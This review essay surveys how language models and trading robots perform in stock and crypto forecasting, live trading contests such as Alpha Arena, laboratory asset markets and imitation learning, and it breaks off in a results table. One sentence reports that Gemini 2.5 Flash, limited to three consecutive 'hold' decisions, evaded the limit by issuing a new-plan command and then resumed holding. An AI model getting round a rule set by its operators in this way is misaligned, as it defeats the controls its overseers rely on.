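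Language models make errors of their own. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity available before March 2026. They asked for stock recommendations in three ways, using a simple question, a structured prompt and instructions to reason step by step. The models got financial concepts wrong, carried mistakes from one step into the next and used outdated information. A human reviewer could easily catch an old share price, but finding a mistake in one step of a long valuation might take as much work as redoing it.

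The models look better on narrower forecasting tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, economic data and a few web searches, then tests whether they can predict the direction of earnings estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far, according to a Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor (2026) republished. This score doesn't show that the models outperform analysts, because analysts' forecasts are among the information they receive.

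Results from funds are harder to interpret. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal columnist Jason Zweig looked at exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose shares and, in *AI Caramba*, called their performance "a mixed bag". When he asked Claude to name such funds, it missed several. Most funds run by human managers also lag the market, so mediocre returns do not distinguish AI funds from the rest. A fund's return also depends on its fees, trading costs, position sizes and the kinds of share it is allowed to hold, so two funds using the same model's forecasts could have very different returns over a year.

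The newer work supports only part of the earlier pattern. It still shows that people know things public data leave out, especially in a crisis. But the studies by Ye and by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk do not repeat the comparison that matters most for teamwork, between a strong AI alone and the same AI with human forecasts added.

### Alpha Arena

In live contests, language models have to decide how much to buy and when to sell, as well as make forecasts. The best known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American research company Nof1. In Season 1, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a currency's price and never expire, and traders can use them to bet on a rise (going long) or a fall (going short). The models could also use leverage, which means taking a position larger than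 the money put behind it.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published while the season was running, describes the procedure. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the same instructions, recent prices and trading volumes, some standard indicators and the state of its own account, but no news. The model replied with an action, a position size, a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan. It had no record of its earlier decisions except the positions and plans still open.

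For example, on 19 October, with about $10,259 in its account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at roughly $108,000 each. The position was worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. The model planned to sell at $111,000 for a gain of about $1,840, or at $106,361 for a loss of about $1,030. A fall of just 1.5% would therefore have lost it a tenth of the account. It kept to the plan through 443 further decisions, until the price reached $111,000 almost 16 hours later.

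Sina's review *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (November 2026) gives the final returns. The habits in the last column come from Nof1's trial runs and the early part of the season.

| Model (as available in October 2025) | Final return | Habit that Nof1 reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | Largest positions, highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | Exit points far from the purchase price |
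| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | Hardly ever went short |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | Longest holding times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | Most frequent trading |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | Lowest stated confidence |

Together the six lost 28% of their money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces the founder's own balances, which show a similar gain for the two winners but put Gemini ahead of Grok. In both versions, only Qwen and DeepSeek made a profit.

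Qwen completed 43 trades and Gemini 238, a difference that can matter because of trading costs alone. If each completed trade cost a hypothetical but modest 0.1% of the account, 43 trades would use up about 4% of the money and 238 about 21%. In Nof1's early trials, the models took quick, tiny profits that fees then wiped out. In response, the company changed the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions.

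Small changes in wording or layout also changed the trading. When the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order. Some models hesitated when the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same amount. In another trial, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller 2025 model, to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model got around the limit by issuing a command to set a new trading plan, then went back to holding.

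These findings make it hard to attribute a trading habit to a model. As Sina points out, a tendency to go long may come from the model or from the risk rules in the prompt. The published prompts and reasoning still give an observer far more information than an order book would, although a model's stated reasons may not be trustworthy. Someone studying the archive could learn Qwen's usual position size from a few days of trading, but not whether Qwen trades well.

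### Trading with rivals' scores in view

Season 1.5 ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, with eight models trading tokens that follow US technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model traded in four modes, with a separate $10,000 in each, so the total stake was $320,000. The baseline mode added no restrictions. Monk Mode required strict limits on losses, and Max Leverage encouraged large positions. In Situational Awareness, the models could see each other's account values and rankings.

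Only 6 of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20, then a new and unnamed model, won with a return of 12.11% across its four accounts. Aigazine lists balances for the models behind it from shortly after the season, from a start of $10,000: $8,912 for GPT-5.1, $6,382 for Kimi K2 Thinking, $5,953 for Qwen3-Max and $5,940 for DeepSeek V3.1. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, led on the first day.

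Grok earned 34.59% in Situational Awareness. Its average over four equal accounts was 12.11%, so it must have averaged only about 4.6% in the other three. Grok made 158 trades in this mode, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. At the hypothetical cost of 0.1% per trade, Qwen's trades would have used up about three-quarters of its account, though the real cost depended on the size of each trade.

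In this mode, Grok could see its rivals' scores but not their trades or the reasons for them. A model could learn that it was behind and take more risk, as a fund manager might near the end of a bad year, but it could not copy the leader's method. Sina notes that the experiment cannot separate a reaction to the rankings from a reaction to the market. With one account per model in each mode, chance could also explain why Grok did better in this one. Running every model 20 times with the rankings and 20 times without would be a much better test of whether seeing them helps.

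Qwen's record casts doubt on the idea that each model has a stable trading personality. It made only 43 trades in 17 days in Season 1, but later made 1,418 in a single account over two weeks. The asset, the prompt and the data had all changed between the seasons. A program trained to imitate Qwen in October would have been a poor copy of it in December.

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks the models are good at research and using tools but weigh information poorly, buy at the wrong time, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. Firms that use language models seem to divide the work with these weaknesses in mind. According to Sina, Chinese brokers and asset managers mostly use the models for reading, monitoring and report writing, and leave position sizes and risk limits to quantitative systems and human reviewers.

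All these models are at least a year old. Nof1 plans a second full season with web search, longer reasoning and several steps per decision, but had not started it by late November 2026.

### Currency trading in Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong ran a longer contest with newer models. Its Agentic Trader project began in April 2026 and gave ten models $100,000 each, along with the same tools, leverage settings and live market data. The models could trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals. The researchers prescribed no strategy.

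After six weeks, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reported returns ranging from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. Kimi and Seed, a ByteDance model, also did well, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax lost money. (In one passage the same release credits Kimi with the strongest return, although its main results put Qwen first.)

Frequent trading again brought no advantage. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in the versions available that April, each made more than 1,000 trades. Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite each made between 500 and 800. Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200 and was not among the leaders, so trading rarely was not enough to lead either. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, which limited both its gains and its losses.

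Other models had also come out ahead in the same laboratory's tests of reasoning. The researchers conclude that skill at answering questions does not carry over directly to trading. That may be right, but six weeks of trading is a noisy measurement, and if it is mostly noise, the two sets of results would differ even if the skill did carry over. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena's first season and last in Hong Kong, while Qwen won both contests but lost about 40% in the season between them. The model versions and markets were different each time, so these results rule out neither lasting skill nor pure luck.

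### Tomorrow's newspaper

In *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026), the investment firm Elm Wealth describes its simulation, which removes much of the difficulty of forecasting and so makes the other skills easier to see. A player sees Wednesday's front page of the Wall Street Journal, which covers Tuesday's events, and trades at Monday's closing price. The position ends at Tuesday's close, after the market has reacted. Players can bet on a rise or fall in the S&P 500 and in 30-year US Treasury bonds, on 15 days between 2008 and 2022.

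In 2023, Elm gave $50 each to 118 volunteers, most of them graduate students of finance, and let them trade with up to 50 times leverage. About half lost money, one in six went bust, and the average player finished with $51.62. About 60,000 members of the public later played with imaginary money and did substantially worse.

Four language models, in versions from the first half of 2026, then played ten rounds each with an imaginary $1 million. The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket* reports that Claude finished with an average of $2.6 million and ChatGPT with $1.5 million. Grok finished with $970,000, and Gemini lost about half its money. No model predicted the direction of prices correctly much more than 60% of the time, yet their average leverage ranged from seven to twelve. At a leverage of twelve, a 5% move in the wrong direction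 costs 60% of the account, and American shares have moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000.

The size of a bet can matter more than the forecast. Suppose a player is right on six days out of ten and prices move by 2% every day. With a leverage of 5, each day adds or removes 10% of her money, and after ten days she has gained 16%. With the same forecasts, she gains 22% at a leverage of 10, loses 2% at 20, and loses 29% at 25.

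Elm also invited five professional macro traders, who bet on how markets respond to political and economic events. All five made a profit, with an average return of 130%. They were right 63% of the time, only slightly more often than the models. But they bet heavily when they felt confident and often did not bet. The students bet no more when the news made the market's reaction easy to predict.

Claude's average gain of 160% was higher than the professionals', but this doesn't make it the better trader. A few lucky rounds with high leverage can pull up an average, and Elm's researchers believe that both Claude and ChatGPT benefited from luck. The comparison also includes only five professionals, who were not told, as the models were, to act as a middle-aged investor with all their savings at stake. Still, the results suggest having a model judge the direction of a bet and an experienced trader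 decide its size, though Elm did not test this. In Elm's public version, people and models play against each other, with bets hidden until everyone has chosen.

The models were trained after all of those days, so they could have memorized how markets moved. If they had, they would probably have been right far more than 60% of the time. Other tests of trading skill offer no similar evidence against memorization.

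### Why short contests and backtests prove little

Some simple statistics show how little a contest of a few weeks can reveal. The Sharpe ratio divides a trader's average return, above what a safe investment would pay, by the standard deviation of those returns. A trader with an annual ratio of 1 would be valuable to most funds. Average profit grows in proportion to time, but random variation grows only with its square root, so after T years the expected profit, measured in standard deviations, is

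S × √T

where S is the annual Sharpe ratio. For S = 1 and 17 days of round-the-clock trading, the result is 0.22. If returns follow a bell curve, this good trader would still lose money in about 41% of such contests. In a contest of six weeks she would lose in about 37%. To get an expected profit two standard deviations above zero, a common standard of evidence, she would have to trade for four years.

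In contests with many entrants, the winner may also have profited by luck. Jim Moran of the blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading arenas and found at least one profitable model in every one, ThinkAdvisor reports, but the median model made money in only two. If eight models each have an independent 20% chance of profiting by luck, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The median losses are better evidence than the winners' profits, although they also come from short periods. Contests can quickly establish how a model behaves, because hundreds of decisions show whether it trades too often or bets too much.

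The public record may also make AI look worse at trading than it is. Moran expects the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with private research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but says anyone who had one would keep quiet about it. The firms' silence is therefore weak evidence for or against the existence of such bots.

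A backtest can cover decades in an afternoon, but when it tests a language model, the test period usually overlaps with the text the model learned from. If a model is asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data already includes accounts of the pandemic and the crash. Researchers call this lookahead bias. Cao and colleagues could avoid it by training a new program for each year on earlier data alone, but someone using a ready-made language model cannot remove later events from its training data.

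*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas' McCombs School of Business, describes a class in which a group of students tested a language-model strategy that predicted the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly. When they moved the test to the period just after the model's training ended, its performance collapsed. The commentary also cites research on this "profit mirage", in which results fell by 50% or more outside the training period. Hiding company names and dates might help a little, but a model can recognise a famous event from its details.

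Contamination can also come from how researchers divide their data. If they pick test days at random, a program may train on Monday and Wednesday and then be tested on Tuesday, when prices were much the same. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reported this problem in December 2026. Everesteer scored AI agents on how well they ranked futures contracts, using a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. In 26 of 28 runs, the score on randomly chosen days was more than 0.2 higher than on a private test. The gap was narrower when the test days came after the training days.

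Testing a model on data from after its training ended avoids lookahead bias, but hardly any such data exist on the day the model is released. For a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, it would take four years to collect enough data to distinguish skill from luck, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

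## Laboratory markets with people and trading robots

It can take years to tell skill from luck in a live contest, and nobody can say for certain what the assets were worth. In a laboratory market, researchers set the asset's value, repeat the same market with different people, and know which orders came from a robot.

### The bubble experiment

Many of these experiments adapt a design that Smith, Suchanek and Williams published in 1988. Participants start with cash and shares and trade through an order book for 15 periods. Each share pays a random dividend at the end of every period and becomes worthless after the last one. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) uses dividends of $0, $0.25, $0.50 and $1.25 with equal probability, which average $0.50. A share's fundamental value is therefore $0.50 times the number of dividends still to come, and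 participants learn this before they start.

| Period | Dividends still to come | Fundamental value | Most that a share could still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $7.50 | $18.75 |
| 5 | 11 | $5.50 | $13.75 |
| 10 | 6 | $3.00 | $7.50 |
| 15 | 1 | $0.50 | $1.25 |

The price should fall by 50 cents a period, but it usually starts too low, climbs far above the fundamental value and collapses near the end. Someone who pays $5 for a share in period 10 will collect only $3 on average by keeping it. Either she has misunderstood the market or she hopes to sell to somebody who will pay more.

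Professional traders produce bubbles too. Bubbles shrink when the same group repeats the market, when the instructions are very detailed, or when participants have little cash. Doubts about other people also seem to matter. *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) describes an experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan in which all participants answered test questions about the market. Bubbles were smaller when participants were reminded that everyone else had answered them too. In another experiment, by Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, one person traded with five programs, knowing that they would trade only at the fundamental value, and no bubble formed. Results like these gave researchers some reason to hope that robots would make prices more sensible.

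### Contests between people and the researchers' robots

IBM ran the first experiment with people and programs in the same order-book market, using an older, simpler design. In this design, each buyer has a private limit, the most she may pay for a unit, and each seller has a private minimum. If a buyer with a limit of $1.50 pays $1.00 to a seller with a minimum of $0.20, the buyer earns $0.50 and the seller earns $0.80. The researchers know all the limits and minimums, so they can calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. A trader's efficiency is her profit as a percentage of what she would earn if every trade were at that price.

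In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001), six people traded with six copies of a program, either MGD or ZIP. MGD uses recent trading to estimate the chance that each possible price will lead to a trade, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. Suppose it is selling a unit for which it must get at least $1.00. If it has an 80% chance of selling at $1.50 and a 40% chance at $1.80, its expected profits are $0.40 and $0.32, so it asks $1.50. ZIP raises its profit margin after successful trades and lowers it after failures. Both programs adjust to the market only in ways their programmers specified, so they are closer to fixed-rule robots than to Q-learning programs.

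The robots won all six runs. They averaged 102.6% efficiency, against 87.6% for the people, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government by computer scientists in Bristol. A group can score above 100% by trading at better prices than the equilibrium price, at the other group's expense. But the people fell 12.4 points short of 100%, while the robots exceeded it by only 2.6. Neither group therefore earned most of the profit that the people missed, probably because suitable buyers and sellers failed to trade with each other. This surprised Das and colleagues, since markets of people alone and of programs alone had both come close to perfect efficiency.

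De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, repeated the contest with newer programs, including one called Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), and the robots won again. The Bristol group then ran contests in which orders arrived on a timetable, six every 170 seconds, instead of only after a trader had completed the last one. Foresight reports that the robots were no longer clearly superior, and in some runs their opponents were finance professionals from a trading conference.

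Later work traced much of people's apparent advantage in a more realistic market to the trading software. De Luca (2015) recounts in *Why Robots Failed* that Cartlidge and Cliff found that the trading program AA accepted the best available price whenever the gap between bid and ask fell below 15% of their average. The program's inventor had specified 1%. With a bid of 190 and an ask of 210, the gap is 10%, so the faulty robot would buy at 210 immediately instead of waiting for a better price. After Cartlidge and Cliff reduced the threshold, the robots outperformed the people.

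The robots had a second handicap, because they could work on only one order at a time while people could keep several open. This made no difference when each order arrived after the last was complete, but it mattered when orders piled up. In 24 ten-minute contests with economics students in Madrid, De Luca found that people never outperformed robots that could manage several orders at once. The timetable of orders had therefore affected the result, but mainly by exposing weaknesses that a programmer could fix.

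*Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* (Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, 2022) reviews several other contests, which also give mixed results. Gjerstad found that a patient version of a program earned more than an impatient one, whose frequent new orders moved the price against it. Peng and colleagues found that people beat fast ZIP robots in every type of market tested except one with equal numbers of people and robots on each side. In an experiment by Feldman and Friedman, robots generally earned more than people, but people could do better during crashes. If people and robots do well at different times, a team might benefit from having both, although they competed with each other in these markets.

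### What an arbitrage robot takes from people

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, measured how much a robot earns from people and whether its trading improves prices. Their market has two shares, A and B. In each of ten periods, B pays the same dividend as A plus 24 units of cash. With five dividends left, B should therefore cost 120 more than A.

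Suppose one participant bids 260 for B while another offers A at 130. A robot can sell B and buy A, which brings in 130. The rules let traders sell a few shares they do not have. The robot must then pay the extra 24 on B five times, 120 in total, which leaves a certain profit of 10. People usually miss such opportunities.

The researchers compared three robots over 40 sessions with 344 participants. The fast robot traded as soon as an opportunity appeared. The slow one waited until people had taken four more actions in the market, by which time the opportunity might have gone. The third robot posted offers of its own. When someone bid for A, for example, it posted a matching bid for B at a price that would guarantee it a profit.

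| Robot in the market | Average mismatch between the two prices | Robot's earnings | Earnings as a share of the starting wealth of nine participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – | – |
| Slow | 18% | 329 | 0.9% |
| Fast | 18% | 993 | 2.6% |
| Posts its own offers | 10% | 1,220 | 3.2% |

The fast robot earned three times as much as the slow one but brought the prices no closer together. The robot that posted offers cost people the most money, but it was also the only one to bring prices closer to fundamental value. The average error fell from 38% to 22% for share B, but only from 38% to 34% for share A, a drop that could be chance. The researchers had not expected any improvement, because the robot's rules don't use fundamental value.

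The robots did no more harm to people who scored badly on a short reasoning test, or who traded too much, than to others. Each market had only one robot, but Angerer and colleagues expect that competition between robots that post offers would improve prices further and leave less profit for their owners.

A robot can also mislead people about what others know. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a share was worth either a high or a low amount, and a third of the 12 participants knew which. A robot pushed up the price by buying ten shares, then sold them. Everyone knew a robot was present, but not what it did. The robot did little harm when the share's value was high, but when it was low, the price no longer reflected it properly. Uninformed participants saw the price rise and could not tell whether the rise came from buyers with good news or from the robot.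 The robot usually lost money, so a supervisor who looked only for profitable manipulation would usually have missed it.

### Expecting a robot

People might trade differently merely because they believe a robot is present. To test this, Farjam and Kirchkamp first asked 12 people how they expected a trading program to behave in the bubble experiment. They turned the answers into a word cloud and showed it to all participants in the main experiment, to give them a similar idea of what a robot does.

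Some groups then learned that only people would trade. Others learned that a robot might take part, although none did. (A further set of groups did trade with a robot, so the statement was true.) The comparison covers 12 markets of each of the first two types, with six people in each market. Prices stayed closer to fundamental value in the groups that thought a robot might be present. In Farjam and Kirchkamp's statistical model, the odds that this expectation reduced bubbles are 20,000 to 1.

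These odds are probably too high. The model allows for one group's prices being higher than another's throughout, but not for some groups having larger bubbles by chance. With only 12 groups on each side, a few unusually calm ones could account for part of the effect. All the participants were men. Of the 72 who had been uncertain whether a robot was active, only 13 said they thought one had been.

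Angerer and colleagues later tested the same idea and found no significant effect. They ran 16 sessions without robots, announcing in half of them that a robot might be trading and not mentioning robots in the rest. The average distance from fundamental value was 0.32 with the announcement and 0.43 without it. Farjam and Kirchkamp would predict a difference in this direction, but eight sessions in each group are too few to rule out chance. The lack of a significant effect is therefore only weak evidence against one.

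How the robot is described may also matter. Farjam and Kirchkamp's participants saw a word cloud that people like themselves had produced, while Angerer and colleagues revealed nothing about the robot's strategy. In an experiment by Leal and Hanaki, which Bao and colleagues also review, some participants read that a robot might take advantage of human traders by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. Others read about a robot that would make trading easier. Both descriptions made people's first price forecasts higher and more varied, and neither brought prices closer to fundamental value. People may trade more cautiously if they expect a robot to be sensible, but they don't have that reason for caution if they expect it to push prices around.

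Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that regulators could reduce bubbles by reminding people that they share the market with algorithms. This would be cheap to try, but the evidence for it comes from a single laboratory, and traders in real markets have known about algorithms for years.

### Robots under the participants' control

Asparouhova and colleagues let each participant start a simple robot and still trade manually. A maker robot keeps an offer in the order book at a price its owner has chosen. A taker robot posts no offer but trades immediately when someone else makes an offer at the chosen price or better. Nobody could see whether a robot or a person was on the other side of a trade.

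The researchers expected robots to reduce bubbles because a participant has to choose a price before starting one, and the obvious choice is the fundamental value. They expected a stronger effect when people had to commit to the robot. In one version of the experiment, participants could stop or replace their robots at any time. In another, a robot kept running until the end of the period. A third version kept this rule and penalized participants who did not start a robot in time.

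| | Manual trading only | Robots can be stopped | Robots cannot be stopped | Robots compulsory and cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Average distance of price from fundamental value | $1.79 | $1.72 | $2.09 | $1.61 |
| Robots started per period | – | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Trades per period | 33.7 | 29.5 | 20.3 | 44.7 |

Robots took part in most trades, yet bubbles were about as large as before. None of the differences in the second row is statistically significant, but 17 sessions are too few to show that robots have no effect. For robots that participants could stop, the paper's estimates are compatible with bubbles anywhere from about a quarter smaller to about a sixth larger. This range may be too narrow, because the analysis treats the 15 periods of a session as independent, although a bubble carries over from one period to the next.

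The gap between bid and ask was wider in the robot sessions until about period 10, and sudden price jumps and crashes were common in the first period. In the first robot session, participants started 35 robots in that period but had only about five running at any moment, because they kept stopping robots and starting new ones to try out prices. The market price swung as they did so. In an analysis that controlled for differences between periods, however, sudden price moves were significantly more frequent only where robots were compulsory.

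The odds of a crash were about two-thirds lower for trades that involved a manual order. Manual orders seem to have calmed the market, but people may instead have traded manually when it was already calm. However, small manual orders that traded immediately were associated with sudden price rises.

### Choosing a robot and stopping it

In the experiment, participants who could stop their robots were not significantly more likely to use one at all than participants who had to let it run. This gives little support to the idea that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can override it. Participants who could stop their robots started more than twice as many per period, but mainly because they kept stopping and restarting them. The penalty increased use by about 17 percentage points.

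Habit was a much better predictor. A participant who had used a robot in one period was 69 percentage points more likely to use one in the next. Making a profit in the previous period had no measurable effect. People who choose a trading tool this way could keep a bad one for a long time, although a single three-minute period gives them little evidence to judge it by.

Where stopping was possible, participants started an average of 11.2 robots per period and stopped 9.4. They switched directly to a different robot only about once per period. A robot's price stays fixed while the share loses 50 cents of value every period, so even a well-chosen robot soon needs a new price. Participants may have stopped robots often for this reason rather than out of distrust. A system that adjusted to the falling value by itself would need far fewer overrides, and the remaining ones would be better evidence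 of its owner's judgement.

There is weak evidence that people stopped more robots after periods when prices were far from fundamental value. Stopping them could help if the robots were making the bubble worse, or do harm if they were selling at inflated prices. The paper does not separate good overrides from bad ones. The market results show only that the freedom to stop a robot did not noticeably improve prices.

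### Did it pay to combine robots and manual trading?

Participants who used robots did not earn more on average. But when Asparouhova and colleagues considered both the number of robots a participant started and the percentage of her orders that came from robots, they found that each extra robot was associated with earnings 1.78 higher, and each extra percentage point with earnings 1.44 lower. The best results therefore came from starting many robots but still doing much of the trading manually.

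The paper gives these amounts in cents, but they are probably in experimental dollars. Because earnings varied by about $70 from person to person, an effect of one or two cents would be far too small to detect in a sample of 90. If the unit is dollars, the pattern is large compared with average earnings of $248. Two participants who started the same number of robots would differ by $72 in earnings if one relied on robots for 50 percentage points more of her orders.

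This apparent complementarity may be due to selection. Participants chose how to trade, and Asparouhova and colleagues point out that people who are good at choosing the right robot at the right moment may also be better manual traders. Such people might have earned just as much without robots. Earnings could also affect robot use. The trading platform stops accepting a robot's buy orders when its owner runs out of cash, so someone who does well early can keep using robots for longer.

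Even if the combination did cause higher earnings, not everyone could benefit. A group's total earnings depend on the starting cash and the random dividends, so participants can only win money from each other. If one person gains $50 by using robots cleverly, the others lose $50 between them. The experiment can therefore show only that some people may gain an advantage over the rest, not that people with robots create more value than people without them.

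The existing experiment randomly assigned people to different versions of the market but let each person choose her own mix of robot and manual trading. A better test would randomly assign people within the same market to trade manually, through robots, or both ways. If those allowed to do both still earned the most, selection could not explain it. Still, the participants who left most of their trading to robots tended to earn less, which is in some tension with the advice from E. P. Chan that opens the paper, that traders should rarely override a model by hand.

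### Robots that leave no trace

Suppose a participant sets a taker robot to buy at $4 while the price stays at $6. The robot never sends an order, so someone who later studies every order and trade will find no sign of it, even though it was running the whole time and would have bought at once if anyone had offered a share at $4.

In the laboratory, Asparouhova and colleagues could count every robot, including those that never acted. About 40% were takers. They cite a study of real markets by Menkveld in which takers started only one in five trades involving robots, and conclude that market records make such robots look rarer than they are. The principle is sound, but the 40% is a share of robots, while Menkveld's figure is a share of trades. The participants also had only two types of robot to choose from, and there is no reason to think that professional firms would choose in the same proportions.

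Hidden robots matter most in a crisis. If many firms have programs waiting to sell when the price falls by 10%, trading records from an ordinary year won't reveal them, and they may all sell at once when the price does fall that far. An observer who learns how a market works from past trades would therefore be least prepared for a crisis. Inferring a trader's intentions is even harder, because its strategy includes what it was ready to do in other circumstances.

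Researchers who study real markets cannot observe fundamental value, so they judge the quality of prices with indirect tests. One common test compares how much prices vary over short and long intervals. Asparouhova and colleagues applied this test to their own data, for which they knew the fundamental value, and it gave the wrong answer. Claims that algorithms have improved prices in real markets rest partly on tests of this kind.

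Which robots people choose also depends on the market's rules. In an experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas that Bao and colleagues describe, participants could run a robot that offers to buy and sell, or a "sniper" that trades against offers their owners have been too slow to update. They could also pay for a faster connection. Compared with continuous trading, batch clearing led fewer people to choose snipers and led people to spend less on speed.

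### Students and simple robots

Most participants were students who had received brief training that day. Professionals also produce bubbles, so inexperience does not fully explain them. But Asparouhova and colleagues cite an experiment by Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Domènech in which groups with low scores on tests of cognitive ability produced the usual bubbles and groups with high scores produced none. If a trading desk resembles the high-scoring groups, robots would have much less mispricing to correct. Professionals also work with the same system for months and could learn when to stop it, which a student can hardly do in one afternoon.

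The robots were even less typical of current practice than the people. The participants' robots followed a fixed price and could not forecast, learn from their losses or explain a trade, so nobody could study a robot's reasoning or trust a robot too much because its explanation was persuasive. An experiment with language-model traders would have to deal with both possibilities.

The bubble experiment also leaves out an important way a robot can complement its owner, which is by having different information. Everyone in it knows the possible dividends and how many are left, so a robot can add speed and discipline but no knowledge that its owner lacks. A better test of teamwork would give each participant one private signal and their system another, and the participant would decide how much weight to give each.

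## Experiments on imitation between traders and systems

The robots in those laboratory markets could not learn from the people around them, but learning systems can. A designer may train one on an expert's trades, and a language model may pick up trading habits from human writing without anyone intending it. People copy trades too, sometimes by pressing a button on a broker's website. These forms of imitation usually pass on a way of trading without the reasons for it.

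### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. Suppose an expert carries out the earlier task of selling 10,000 shares within an hour, while a program records each situation and what she does in it. For each situation, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible action. If she sold 500 shares and the network gave that action a probability of 20%, its error score is −ln(0.20), or 1.61. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability, perhaps to 25%, which lowers the score to 1.39. After many passes through the record, the designers let the network trade by itself.

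This procedure doesn't measure profit, so an expensive mistake and a harmless one can get the same score. The record also leaves out anything the expert knew that wasn't in the order book. If she sold because a client had called, training will link the sale to whatever the order book showed at the time.

Another problem is that the record contains only situations the expert reached. If she always keeps close to her schedule, the record has no example of a trader who is 3,000 shares behind with ten minutes left. A clone that sells too little a few times will end up in that position, with nothing to imitate. Its next action may well be worse, taking it even further from anything in the record.

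Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let e be the chance that the clone errs at any step while it is still in familiar situations, let T be the number of steps, and let each bad step cost 1. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step then costs T, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

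e·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e·T(T + 1)/2

which grows in proportion to e·T². With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 5 over 100 steps and 20 over 200 steps. If the clone recovered at once from every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2.

A clone needs examples of recovery to learn how to recover from its mistakes. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to collect such examples. The designers let the clone act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, add her answers to the training data and retrain the clone. After several rounds, the loss grows only in proportion to e·T, provided that recovering from a single mistake adds a limited amount of loss. This condition can fail in trading, because a heavily leveraged account may never recover from one bad position. The method also takes a lot of the expert's time, and she has to judge situations she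 would never have got into.

### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the clone's behavior from the expert's. The discriminator receives pairs of a situation and an action, some from the clone and some from the expert, and estimates the probability that each pair came from the clone. The clone's reward is the negative natural logarithm of that estimate, so an estimate of 90% gives a reward of 0.11 and an estimate of 20% gives 1.61. Reinforcement learning then makes the clone harder to detect, while the designers keep retraining the discriminator to detect the improved clone.

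This reduces the problem of drift. A clone that has fallen 3,000 shares behind can be identified as a clone by that position alone, so it learns to avoid getting there. But it needs a market to practise in, usually a simulation built from past prices, which do not react to its orders.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses this method as the first stage of a stock-trading program. Four of its five "experts" are well-known trading rules, such as buying shares that have recently risen, and the fifth is a reinforcement learning agent, so none of them is human. One of the methods it is compared with is named after human feedback, but that method also gets its feedback from technical trading rules.

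The researchers blend the five experts before imitating them, giving more weight to those with higher Sharpe ratios and none to those with negative ones. The blending method sorts each expert's behaviour and averages the entries that share a rank. In a simplified example with equal weights, one expert buys 100, 200 and 300 shares on three occasions and another buys 300, 400 and 500, so the blended expert buys 200, 300 and 400. The actual method sorts and averages situations and actions together, along many randomly chosen directions. If the account could not afford a blended trade, the program replaces it with the nearest possible one.

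The program first learns to imitate the blended expert on data from 2010 to 2020, then trains for profit on data from 2021 to 2023. Throughout, a safety rule changes any trade that risks pushing the account too far below its previous peak. The test ran from January 2024 to September 2025 on 30 shares in each of four markets, with a 0.1% fee on every trade.

| Market | Imitation, then training for profit | Best rival method | Best of the five experts' strategies | Buying and holding |
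|---|---|---|---|---|
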